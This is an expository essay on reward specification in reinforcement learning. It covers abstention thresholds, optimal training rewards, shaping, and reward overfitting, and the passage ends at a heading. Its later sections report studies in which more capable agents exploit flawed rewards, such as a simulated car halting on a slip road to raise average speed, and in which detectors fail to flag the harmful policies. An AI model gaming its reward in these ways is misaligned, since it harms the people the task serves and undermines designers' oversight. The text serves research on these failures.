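# Reward specification when the best solution depends on the agent's abilities or the user's preferences

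## Tasks whose best solution depends on the agent and the user

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses "reward specification" to mean giving an agent a reward function, which determines the number the agent receives for what it does. Roy notes that many researchers never face this problem, because established benchmarks come with rewards already defined. Anyone who builds a system for real use has to specify the reward themselves. This is harder than usual when the best solution depends on what the system can do and who is using it, because nobody can write that solution down in advance. For example, if a question-answering system has a 60 per cent chance of getting a question right, it should perhaps answer a user who will check the answer, and decline to answer one who will act on it unchecked.

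### Policies, rewards and the designer's own measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions or outputs. The agent's return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 counts for 0.8 one step ahead and 0.64 two steps ahead. A policy's value is its average return from the starting state, and the goal of training is to find a policy with a high value.

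The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A chatbot that answers one question fits this definition as a one-step MDP, where the question is the state, the response is the action, and the return is the reward for that response.

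In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define a solution as a policy whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions, and point out that the environment alone therefore does not determine it. They consider only one agent and one user, and leave aside whose preferences should count when there are several users. That question is much of the difficulty in tasks whose best solution depends on the agent and the user.

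The designer's metric is the measure by which the people responsible for a system judge its behaviour, whether a benchmark score or just a considered opinion. The training reward is the number the agent is set to maximise. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a thought experiment in which Alice has a task in mind and must construct a reward function that gets Bob, a reward-maximising learning agent, to do it. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive or represent, and the reward she gives him need not be her own metric. The reward is misspecified if maximising it leads to behaviour she did not want. Bob's regret under a given reward is how much worse the policy he settles on is than the best available one under that reward.

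The harm a misspecified reward does also depends on the agent's ability. Leike and colleagues observe that a higher-performing agent is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but also better at avoiding unsafe states. The same flaw can therefore be harmless at one level of ability and serious at another, and it is not obvious beforehand which will be worse.

### When to answer and when to decline

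Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the system answers correctly with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c,

which is positive exactly when p > c/(1 + c). He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive this threshold for language models and remark that a fixed penalty represents only one risk preference. Take two users, then. For one of them a wrong answer costs as much as a right answer is worth (c = 1), and for the other it costs four times as much (c = 4). Their thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8. Two models are available, one with a success probability of 0.6 on the question and one with 0.85. The expected reward for answering is:

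| | Weaker model, p = 0.6 | Stronger model, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient user, c = 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Strict user, c = 4 | −1.0 | 0.25 |

Declining is worth 0 in every cell, so only the weaker model with the stricter user should decline. No rule based on the model alone or the user alone gets all four cells right. The best rule based on the model has the weaker model always decline, which gives up 0.2 with the lenient user. The best rule based on the user has both models decline for every strict user, which gives up the 0.25 that the stronger model could have gained.

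p depends on both the model and the question, so one model should answer some questions and decline others for the same user. If the model follows the threshold exactly and estimates p accurately, p meets the threshold for every question it answers, and so does its accuracy over all those questions. He et al. call this idealised behaviour, and a trained model may misestimate p.

The penalty for a wrong answer can also be calculated from a required confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set the penalty at t/(1 − t) for a required confidence t, so a requirement of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where abstaining (declining to answer) never has a higher expected score than a guess that has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. They think the penalty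 would ideally reflect likely real-world harm, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions instead. Without a stated threshold, no single model is best in general unless it is always correct.

A model has a confidence threshold in practice even if nobody has given it one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this threshold for Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. With question difficulty held at its average, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 38.6 per cent. By the formula, that threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63 for a wrong answer. It would be wrong for both users in the table, and furthest from what the strict user needs.

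### Where ability comes in, and where preference does

In the table, a model's ability limits which outcomes it can achieve. Both users would most like a correct answer every time, which is worth 1 to each of them, but neither model can provide that. The best available policy differs between the two models, even though the designer's metric stays the same.

The best reward for training can also depend on the agent's ability. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Sorg, distinguish reward that defines a task from reward that lays "bread crumbs" towards it. A perfect learner needs only the first kind. A limited learner is one whose planning, memory, model or training cannot find the best behaviour for its reward, and it may do better by the designer's metric when it maximises a different reward. Researchers call the search for the best such substitute the optimal reward problem. In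 the answer-or-decline task, for example, suppose the weaker model acts as though its 0.6 chance of being right were 0.85. Under the strict user's true penalty of 4, it answers and loses 1.0 on average. Raising the penalty to 6 in training raises the threshold for answering to 0.857, so the model correctly declines.

The designer can also write ability into the reward formula. The rewards 1, 0 and −c don't contain the probability p, which enters only when someone calculates the expected reward. A formula that rewards declining only if the model fails most of ten sampled attempts at the same question does contain an estimate of p, so identical behaviour is rewarded differently as the model improves. People who give rewards in person seem to do something similar without planning to. Abel and colleagues cite work by MacGlashan and others in which human rewards tended to depend on the learner's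 entire policy, not just its current state. A drawback of this type of reward is that the agent can influence the success rate on which it depends.

The cost c depends on the user, so a change of user moves the threshold without affecting p. More training raises p but leaves the threshold unchanged. Running the model many times gives an estimate of p but not of c, which has to come from the user, either as a stated number or through a user-conditioned reward (a reward model that receives information about the user as well as the request and the response). The alternative is a pooled reward, which is fitted to many users as if they were one person. In the example, averaging the two costs gives c = 2.5 and a threshold of about 0.71, so the weaker model declines for everyone, including the user it could have helped.

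### When no penalty yields the wanted choice

In the example, the designer only has to find the right number for c, but sometimes there is no right number. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a table. The agent can take one of two routes. Route A passes through a bad state for exactly one step and then reaches the goal. Route B avoids bad states and reaches the goal unless the agent slips, with probability s, into a bad state that it can never leave. Route A never succeeds because it always enters a bad state. Route B succeeds with probability 1 − s, so it is the better choice whenever s is less than 1.

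Now try to say this with rewards. Let the goal be worth 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let the discount factor be 0.8. Counted from the first step after the choice, route A is worth 0.8 − r. On route B the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − s, and with probability s it pays r for ever, which after discounting comes to r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. So B is worth 0.8(1 − s) − 5rs, and it beats A only if

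r(1 − 5s) > 0.8s.

When the slip probability s is 0.1, any penalty r above 0.16 produces the wanted choice. Once s reaches 0.2, no penalty works, however large. At s = 0.3, for example, the term in brackets is negative, so the inequality holds only for r below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

This happens because a discounted sum counts visits. One certain visit to a bad state counts as 1, and a 0.3 chance of endless visits counts as 1.5. Raising the penalty multiplies both figures by the same factor, so it never reverses their order, but the designer cared about the probability of no visits at all. Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a little contrived. They report seeing the same problem in large and natural state spaces but don't present those cases. They treat the slip probability as a feature of the environment, but it also depends on the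 robot, so a penalty that works for one robot can fail for a clumsier successor on the same floor.

They wanted a sturdier specification because, if reward values need changing whenever the environment changes, the designer must try several rewards and repeat the learning each time in the place where the agent will work. That defeats much of the purpose of autonomous learning. They compare a reward function to a program that takes an MDP as input and produces a policy, and they want one program that works on every input. Their proposal, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), states the task as a logical formula, here "no bad state until the goal", and has the agent maximise the probability of satisfying it. Each temporal operator has a small constant chance of expiring at every step. In classical temporal logic, where operators don't expire this way, the best action can depend on whether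 a probability is exactly 1 or slightly less, which no finite amount of experience can determine.

Under the GLTL formula, the agent takes route B at every slip probability because one added bit of memory records whether a bad state has already occurred, so the penalty applies only once. The added memory makes the problem larger, increasing the number of states in the test grids from 25 to 98.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which has no memory of earlier states and actions. Abel and colleagues define a task in several ways, including as a set of acceptable policies and as a ranking of policies, and prove that such tasks exist under each definition. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. A smaller example shows why. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that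 choose a different action in each state. If both of those policies are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so the policies that repeat one action are optimal too. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports failure otherwise. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will be in.

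Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They represent a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that some reward and discount reproduce it if and only if it meets five axioms. Four are the classical conditions for expected utility: any two prospects are comparable, preferences are transitive, mixing two prospects equally with a third does not reverse their order, and any prospect ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. Under the fifth, putting the same experience before two prospects may weaken the preference between them by the discount for that experience, but may not change it in any other way. The two-state task above breaks the fifth axiom, because which action is better in the second state depends on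 what the agent did in the first.

Some ordinary requests also violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of the form "maximise one quantity while keeping another above a floor" can violate the conditions on mixing and break-even gambles. Suppose a user wants as many answers as possible, with at least 80 per cent of them right on average, and a model faces two questions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The model can answer both under this request, because the average is 0.8. Under the penalty of 4 that corresponds to a threshold of 0.8, it should answer only the first. "I need 80 per cent accuracy" can mean an average across answers or a minimum for each one, and using the per-answer penalty adopts the second, more cautious reading without making that choice explicit.

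Bowling and colleagues also treat the case in which the designer and the agent are separate. The designer has its own stream of observations, which may be richer than the agent's, and has preferences over histories of those observations. It computes the reward from its observations and sends it to the agent. The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences. This helps with tasks that vary by user, because the designer's observations can include who is asking or whether a bad state has already occurred. The limits on expression don't affect the answer-or-decline task, because a one-step reward with c as an input expresses it completely. The hard part is obtaining c and p.

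### Estimating ability from a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, produces an estimate of p as a by-product. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, credits GRPO to Shao and colleagues (2024), and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question from the current policy, and a checker gives each attempt 1 or 0. The group's mean reward is therefore the share of attempts that succeed, which serves as an estimate of that policy's ability on that question. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If six of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores +0.58 and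 each failure −1.73. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the method needs no separate model to predict values because it compares attempts only with one another.

The estimate of p is rough. With eight attempts and a true p of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.17, nearly the whole distance from 0.6 to the strict user's threshold. The true p also changes during training. Mroueh proves that repeated GRPO updates on success-or-failure rewards bring the success probability above that of the reference policy. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight attempts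 that is 98 per cent at p = 0.6 but only 15 per cent at p = 0.02, so the model usually learns nothing from questions far beyond its ability.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase the difference between users who penalize wrong answers differently. Suppose a group has six correct answers and two wrong ones. For a user with c = 1 the rewards are 1 and −1, and for a user with c = 4 they are 1 and −4, but after the division the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 for both. As He and colleagues show, this happens in every group with only two distinct rewards. In groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages still depend on c, but such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the difference between the two users.

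## Training rewards fitted to a limited learner

Training an overconfident model with a higher penalty than the user's own, as in the previous section, is one case of the optimal reward problem. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the general problem in 2009 with natural agents in mind, for which evolutionary fitness takes the place of the designer's metric. Jonathan Sorg, working with Singh and Lewis, then applied it to designed agents.

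### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, builds the distinction between the designer's metric and the training reward into a formula. Let G(R) be an agent that tries to maximise the training reward R, let h be the history of observations and actions it produces in its environment, and let U(h) be the score of that history on the designer's metric. The optimal training reward is

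R* = arg max E[U(h) | the agent is G(R)],

where the maximum runs over whatever set of candidate rewards the designer is willing to search. In other words, the designer lets the agent act on each candidate in turn, scores the resulting behaviour on the metric, and keeps the candidate with the highest average score. R* doesn't have to resemble the metric. Because the formula contains the agent, two agents facing the same task can have different optimal rewards.

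Sorg's simplest example is a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. A reward for wins alone comes at most once per game, so the program may struggle to plan towards it or learn from it. Rewarding the program for capturing the opposing queen gives it more frequent guidance, even though the designer doesn't value the capture for its own sake.

The optimal training reward is guaranteed to score at least as well as the designer's own reward if that reward is among the candidates, because the designer could always keep it. This guarantee holds only for the agent and environment used in the comparison, and only if the search is exact, whereas real searches find approximations.

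The agent affects how far the best training reward can depart from the designer's own, as Sorg shows with a simulated forager on a six-by-six grid. A worm is easy to find and worth 0.04 on the designer's metric. A fish is worth 1, but to get one the agent must pick up a worm, carry it to the pond without eating it, and eat there. The agent uses Q-learning, which gradually learns to estimate how much reward follows each action in each state. Sorg searched for the best training reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The agent took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, too little time remained afterwards for learning to fish to be worthwhile, and the best training reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it did the reverse.

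In the middle range, the best training reward reverses the designer's ranking, although the designer values a fish at 25 times a worm throughout. For comparison, Sorg trained agents on the designer's reward plus whichever constant helped most, which does not change the ranking of outcomes. Those agents did not gain from fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

### Six agents

A designer can improve an agent by changing its reward or its settings, meaning everything else about it, such as how far ahead it plans or how fast it learns. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use six types of agent to separate these two kinds of change, and score every agent on the designer's metric.

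| | Settings the designer usually uses | Best settings within the available computing power | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A | B | C |
| Best training reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table only widens the designer's choice, so performance can't fall. C does at least as well as B, which does at least as well as A, and the same ordering holds for F, E and D. Each agent in the bottom row also does at least as well as the one above it. This ordering doesn't determine whether B beats D, and so whether a designer with time for only one improvement should work on the settings or the reward.

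The difference between C and B is the loss caused by the limits. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that E is strictly better than B in many environments, which would mean that a well-chosen reward recovers part of that loss. They also conjecture that a better reward adds nothing once the limits are gone, so that C equals F. The 2010 paper prints E and F there instead of C and F, apparently by mistake. In the later thesis, Sorg states outright that C equals F, because the unlimited settings include every possible rule for turning histories into actions, including the best one.

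The experiments compare A with an approximation of D, rather than B with E, because finding the best settings within the agent's limits is usually intractable. This leaves open whether the designer should have improved the settings instead. One experiment partly addresses this using Acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. Sorg and colleagues varied how finely the agent divided up the space of arm positions and speeds when estimating values. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than changing the resolution. At every resolution, the best reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, and it helped at all but the coarsest.

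### Why a bonus for neglected actions helps

The other four experiments use a simulated bird that forages for worms. In the first, the bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's metric is the average number of worms eaten per step.

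The bird learns a model of its environment from experience and plans d steps ahead with it. From the worst position, a plan must reach eight steps ahead before it includes any reward for eating. The training reward has two parts:

R = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place and situation. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 gives the designer's own reward. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then measured performance over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

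At depth 0 the bird does not plan and moves at random whatever its reward, so the gain from a better reward is zero. At depth 8 and above it can plan all the way to the worm from anywhere, so the designer's reward already produces the best behaviour and the gain is zero again. The gain is largest in between. At some depths, a bird with the best training reward does at least as well as a bird that plans two steps further with the designer's own reward.

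The second part of the reward, a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently, explains the gain. When the worm is beyond the planning depth, every plan gets zero reward from the designer's reward function. All actions therefore tie, and the bird wanders at random, often back into a corridor it has just left. The bonus breaks these ties. It is 1 − 1/1 = 0 for an action the bird last took one step ago, 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, and 0.99 for one it last took a hundred steps ago. Maximising the bonus makes the bird systematically visit places it has not been lately, which soon brings it within planning range of the worm.

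This bonus never fades, whereas many exploration bonuses shrink with the total number of times an agent has tried an action. Those bonuses assume that the agent can stop exploring once it knows its environment. Here the worm keeps moving, so a bird that can't see far enough has to keep searching forever, and the bonus has to last.

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but can't see the worm unless they are on the same square. Its model treats what the bird sees as the complete state, so the bird has no record of which corridors it has checked. In the third and fourth experiments, the bird's flaw is instead a model that is wrong about one part of the map. The table shows worms eaten per step in all three experiments.

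| | Random actions | Designer's own reward | Best training reward | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden until reached | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy square | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the worm is hidden, the bird trained on the designer's own reward eats about two worms in 200,000 steps, while a bird that moves at random eats about 700 times as many. This is probably because the first bird's model treats the chance of finding a worm at each corridor end as fixed, so an end where it once ate keeps looking promising however often it turns out to be empty. The best training reward raises intake to 0.0745, about 65 per cent of the intake of the reference agent, which also cannot see the worm but keeps track of the corridors it has checked since its last meal. The bonus for neglected actions partly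 replaces this missing memory, because it depends on the agent's history and not just on what the agent sees now. In the best reward, this bonus has a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating.

The dark room consists of two squares that look identical to the bird. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps stepping in and out on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes emerge on the other. In the windy environment, a fan usually blows the bird away from the worm, and the model doesn't capture the connection between the wind and the worm's position. Here the best training reward penalises places where the model's recent predictions have been wrong. It also includes a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, because every model is inaccurate at first and the bird would otherwise never build one. With this reward, the bird takes the long way round in both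 environments.

A reward tuned in one environment also worked in the other. The bird earned 0.0782 per step in the wind with the dark-room reward, and 0.0896 in the dark room with the windy reward. Rounding the weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for rarely tried actions barely lowered performance. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. The bird was the same in both environments, so both rewards corrected the same weakness. A designer who misjudges that weakness would choose the wrong correction.

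### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

An older and more cautious way to help a learner is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to make a task easier. It can fail in obvious ways. Sorg describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. If they rewarded it for riding in the right direction but did not penalize it for riding in the wrong one, the bicycle rode in circles and received the extra reward again on each lap.

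Ng, Harada and Russell solved this in 1999 with potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. If potential rises towards the goal, riding towards it pays and riding away costs. Over a whole path, the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues proved that an added reward must have this form if it is to leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the environment.

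The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which a limited learner may never reach. For an agent that plans d steps ahead, the shaping terms cancel within the plan and leave γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), so the shaping acts as a score for the plan's final state. This can help a great deal, but only if the designer already knows how good each state is, which is close to knowing the solution. A potential that depends only on what the bird currently sees also can't reflect which corridors it has searched. Sorg reports that for some agents and environments, even the best shaping reward performs worse than the best training reward.

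Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it remains harmless as the learner improves. A training reward that deliberately changes the optimal policy, such as one that penalises fish, may become harmful.

### Improving a reward while the agent runs

In the experiments so far, the designer had to run the agent repeatedly to compare candidate rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improve the reward during a single lifetime. A planner turns a reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure, so the weights in the reward are indirectly weights of the policy, and standard methods for improving a policy can adjust them. Their algorithm, policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), repeats the following steps:

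1. Plan d steps ahead using the current reward weights θ, which gives each available action a score Q.
2. Choose an action at random with probability proportional to exp(τQ), so that higher-scoring actions are more likely. A larger τ makes the choice less random.
3. Take the action and observe r, the designer's own reward for that step.
4. Calculate how small changes in the weights would have changed the probability μ of the chosen action, and add the result to a decaying record of earlier choices: z ← βz + ∇μ/μ.
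5. Adjust the weights: θ ← θ + αrz, where α is the step size. An optional extra term stops the weights from growing without limit.

If the bird finds a worm, step 5 shifts the weights in the direction that makes its recent choices more likely. Step 4 is the difficult one, because the weights affect the choice only through the planning. Fortunately, the gradient follows the same recursion as planning itself:

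∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b).

Here T(o′ | o, a) is the model's probability of observing o′ after action a, the sum runs over all possible o′, and b is the best action at o′ according to the shorter plan. The agent can therefore calculate the gradient while it plans. Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge, typically to a local optimum of the designer's metric, if the model stays fixed, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and some technical conditions hold. At depth 0 the method reduces to an existing policy-gradient algorithm that does no planning.

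One test of PGRD used a version of the worm environment where one move in ten goes astray. Adjusting the reward helped at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6, the bird could already reach any worm in its plans, and adjusting the reward brought no benefit. When the reward had a separate weight for each combination of observation and action, birds of all depths approached the best possible performance. With a compact reward based on neglected places and actions, birds that planned three to five steps ahead got to that level faster, but birds that planned fewer than three steps ahead never did.

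A reward can even compensate for a wrong model. Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a fixed model in which the corridor walls didn't exist. When the reward had a separate weight for each observation and action, the bird still reached the best possible performance, but took more than ten times as long. Planning further ahead with the wrong model slowed learning, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest.

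Improving a training reward takes computing power that could have gone to deeper planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore compares agents that use the same processor time per decision. One type spends all its time planning for the designer's own reward, while the other plans less deeply and spends the rest improving its training reward. In a small foraging world, improving the reward worked better when agents had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning for the designer's own reward worked better, and at a planning depth of 11 it produced optimal play.

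Bratman and colleagues also tried the method on the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on the standard board. Learning the reward nearly doubled the time per decision for the most thorough planner, but agents that learned their rewards still played better than conventional ones given the same processor time. In a taxi simulation, one part of the system learned which reward to give the planning part in each situation. This worked when the planning part had a correct model from the start and failed when it had to learn one, possibly because the planning part's behaviour kept changing while the other part was learning about it.

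### Whether a fitted reward works for another learner

The same reward worked for one agent in both worm environments, but the evidence that a reward tuned for one learner also works for a different learner is much less encouraging. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way keep whichever reward does best with the learning algorithm at hand, so they are in effect searching informally for the optimal training reward.

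Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model fits its training data at the expense of new data. A learning context, in their terms, consists of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a context D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

score(r₁ in D₁) > score(r₂ in D₁), but score(r₁ in D) < score(r₂ in D),

where D is a wider range of contexts and the scores are on the designer's metric. An optimal training reward can easily be overfitted in this sense, because the search for it considers only one learner. That does no harm if the designer never changes the learner.

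Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The designer's metric counts the steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They allowed nine values for each number and removed the combinations that were plainly wrong, which left 5,196 candidate rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate under each group of settings and ranked the candidates by the metric.

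Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for two identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 were only 0.04 to 0.12, and the correlation between the rankings at two learning rates was 0.11. The candidate reward that gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise did far worse at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.8, and the difference persisted over 1,000 further trials.

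The comparisons between discount factors need some caution, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, even for a perfect learner. Averages over ten trials are also noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero. The comparison between learning rates avoids the first problem. So does another comparison, in which Booth and colleagues ran four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of the rewards, one algorithm averaged 232,055 on the metric over a full training run and another averaged 107. The highest correlation was between PPO and A2C, which both learn a policy directly, and the best reward for both was the designer's metric.

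The experts were 30 people from four American research universities, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, with a bonus for the best-performing agents. Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards that did not encode the task, meaning even a near-perfect planner would have behaved wrongly in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were at opposite corners.

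The figure of 68 per cent for overfitting covers only the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms, but submitted another that scored 1,031 with it. The test left out the algorithm that the expert had picked, so it doesn't show that the final choice was bad for that algorithm.

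Booth and colleagues attribute many of the invalid rewards to experts judging how good each situation was in itself. They found that 83 per cent of the experts set the four numbers this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative amounts otherwise. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step, even though the ranking of situations seems sensible. Almost all the experts added such intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the designer's metric alone.

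As a remedy, Booth and colleagues propose defining the reward twice. One version specifies the task and is used for evaluation. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, like its learning rate, and the designer can choose whatever value works. Sorg makes the same separation, and this separation solves a problem in comparing algorithms fairly. Suppose a researcher removes one component from an algorithm and performance drops. If the reward was tuned with that component in place, performance may have dropped only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

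If the training reward is a setting, it may also make sense to tune it together with the other settings. Automated systems usually find a reward first, fix it, and then tune everything else. Booth and colleagues suspect that searching for the reward and the other settings together, which would mean searching for agent E in the table of six, would work better, but they didn't test this.

### When the learner improves

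When a learner trains for longer or plans more deeply, its old training reward may no longer fit, so leaving that reward in place is a risk. If Sorg and colleagues are right that a separate training reward stops helping once the learner's limits are gone, the designer can eventually go back to using the metric itself.

In the fishing example, Sorg let two agents run for up to 50,000 steps, one with the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and the other with the best reward for 26,000. The first quickly settled on eating worms and kept earning 0.04 per step. The second took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish and overtook the first by step 26,000. The reward suited to the shorter lifetime kept the first agent eating worms even though it now had time to learn to fish. One possible solution is to revise the reward as the learner changes. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement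 Learning Agents*, proposes a method in which an expert teacher does this based on the learner's current policy.

In the fishing example, an outdated reward leads to a missed opportunity. A more capable learner may also maximise a flawed reward in ways that worsen its score on the designer's metric. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed training rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with a similar-sounding one, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with parameter counts varying by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored the results on the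 designer's metric.

For five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned more of the training reward but did worse on the metric. For four of those five, the score on the metric fell suddenly at a certain network size. Smaller networks behaved acceptably, and larger ones switched to a different strategy. Increasing ability in other ways, such as through longer training or more precise actions, also tended to lower the score in the cases tested.

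The clearest case involves a self-driving car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road and kept it there, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

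In the insulin simulation, whether the training reward is flawed depends on the patient. The reward measured only the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels, and larger networks reduced that risk by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, which made the larger network's treatment more expensive. A patient who cares only about risk would prefer the larger network, but one who struggles to pay might be better off with the smaller one.

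Greater ability did no harm under the other four rewards. In Riverraid, for example, the designer's metric was the game score, but one flawed reward favoured surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and survived longer, and because the game also gives points for distance, their scores rose too. This mixed result fits Leike and colleagues' remark that abler agents are both more inventive and better at avoiding trouble. Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. None of their agents was a language model, so the study doesn't establish how a language model's exploitation of flawed scoring changes with its ability.

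Checking beforehand that the training reward tracks the metric would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in nearly all the cases, even in the behaviour of the fully trained networks. The sudden falls also mean that a designer can't rely on extrapolating from smaller networks. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the harmful policies automatically by measuring how much their choices differed from those of a smaller network that people had checked. They tested three detectors on five sets of policies. Each detector did well on some sets, but on at least one set it ranked a harmful policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

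## Rewards based on wrong beliefs about what the agent can do

Designers who choose a reward by trial and error can see what the agent does with each candidate, but most people who give an agent a task have to predict what it will do. They write a reward or request that would produce the right behaviour from the agent they imagine. If the real agent has different abilities, the same reward or request may produce behaviour they did not want. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases a formal definition of reward misspecification on this mismatch.

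### The user's model and the agent's model

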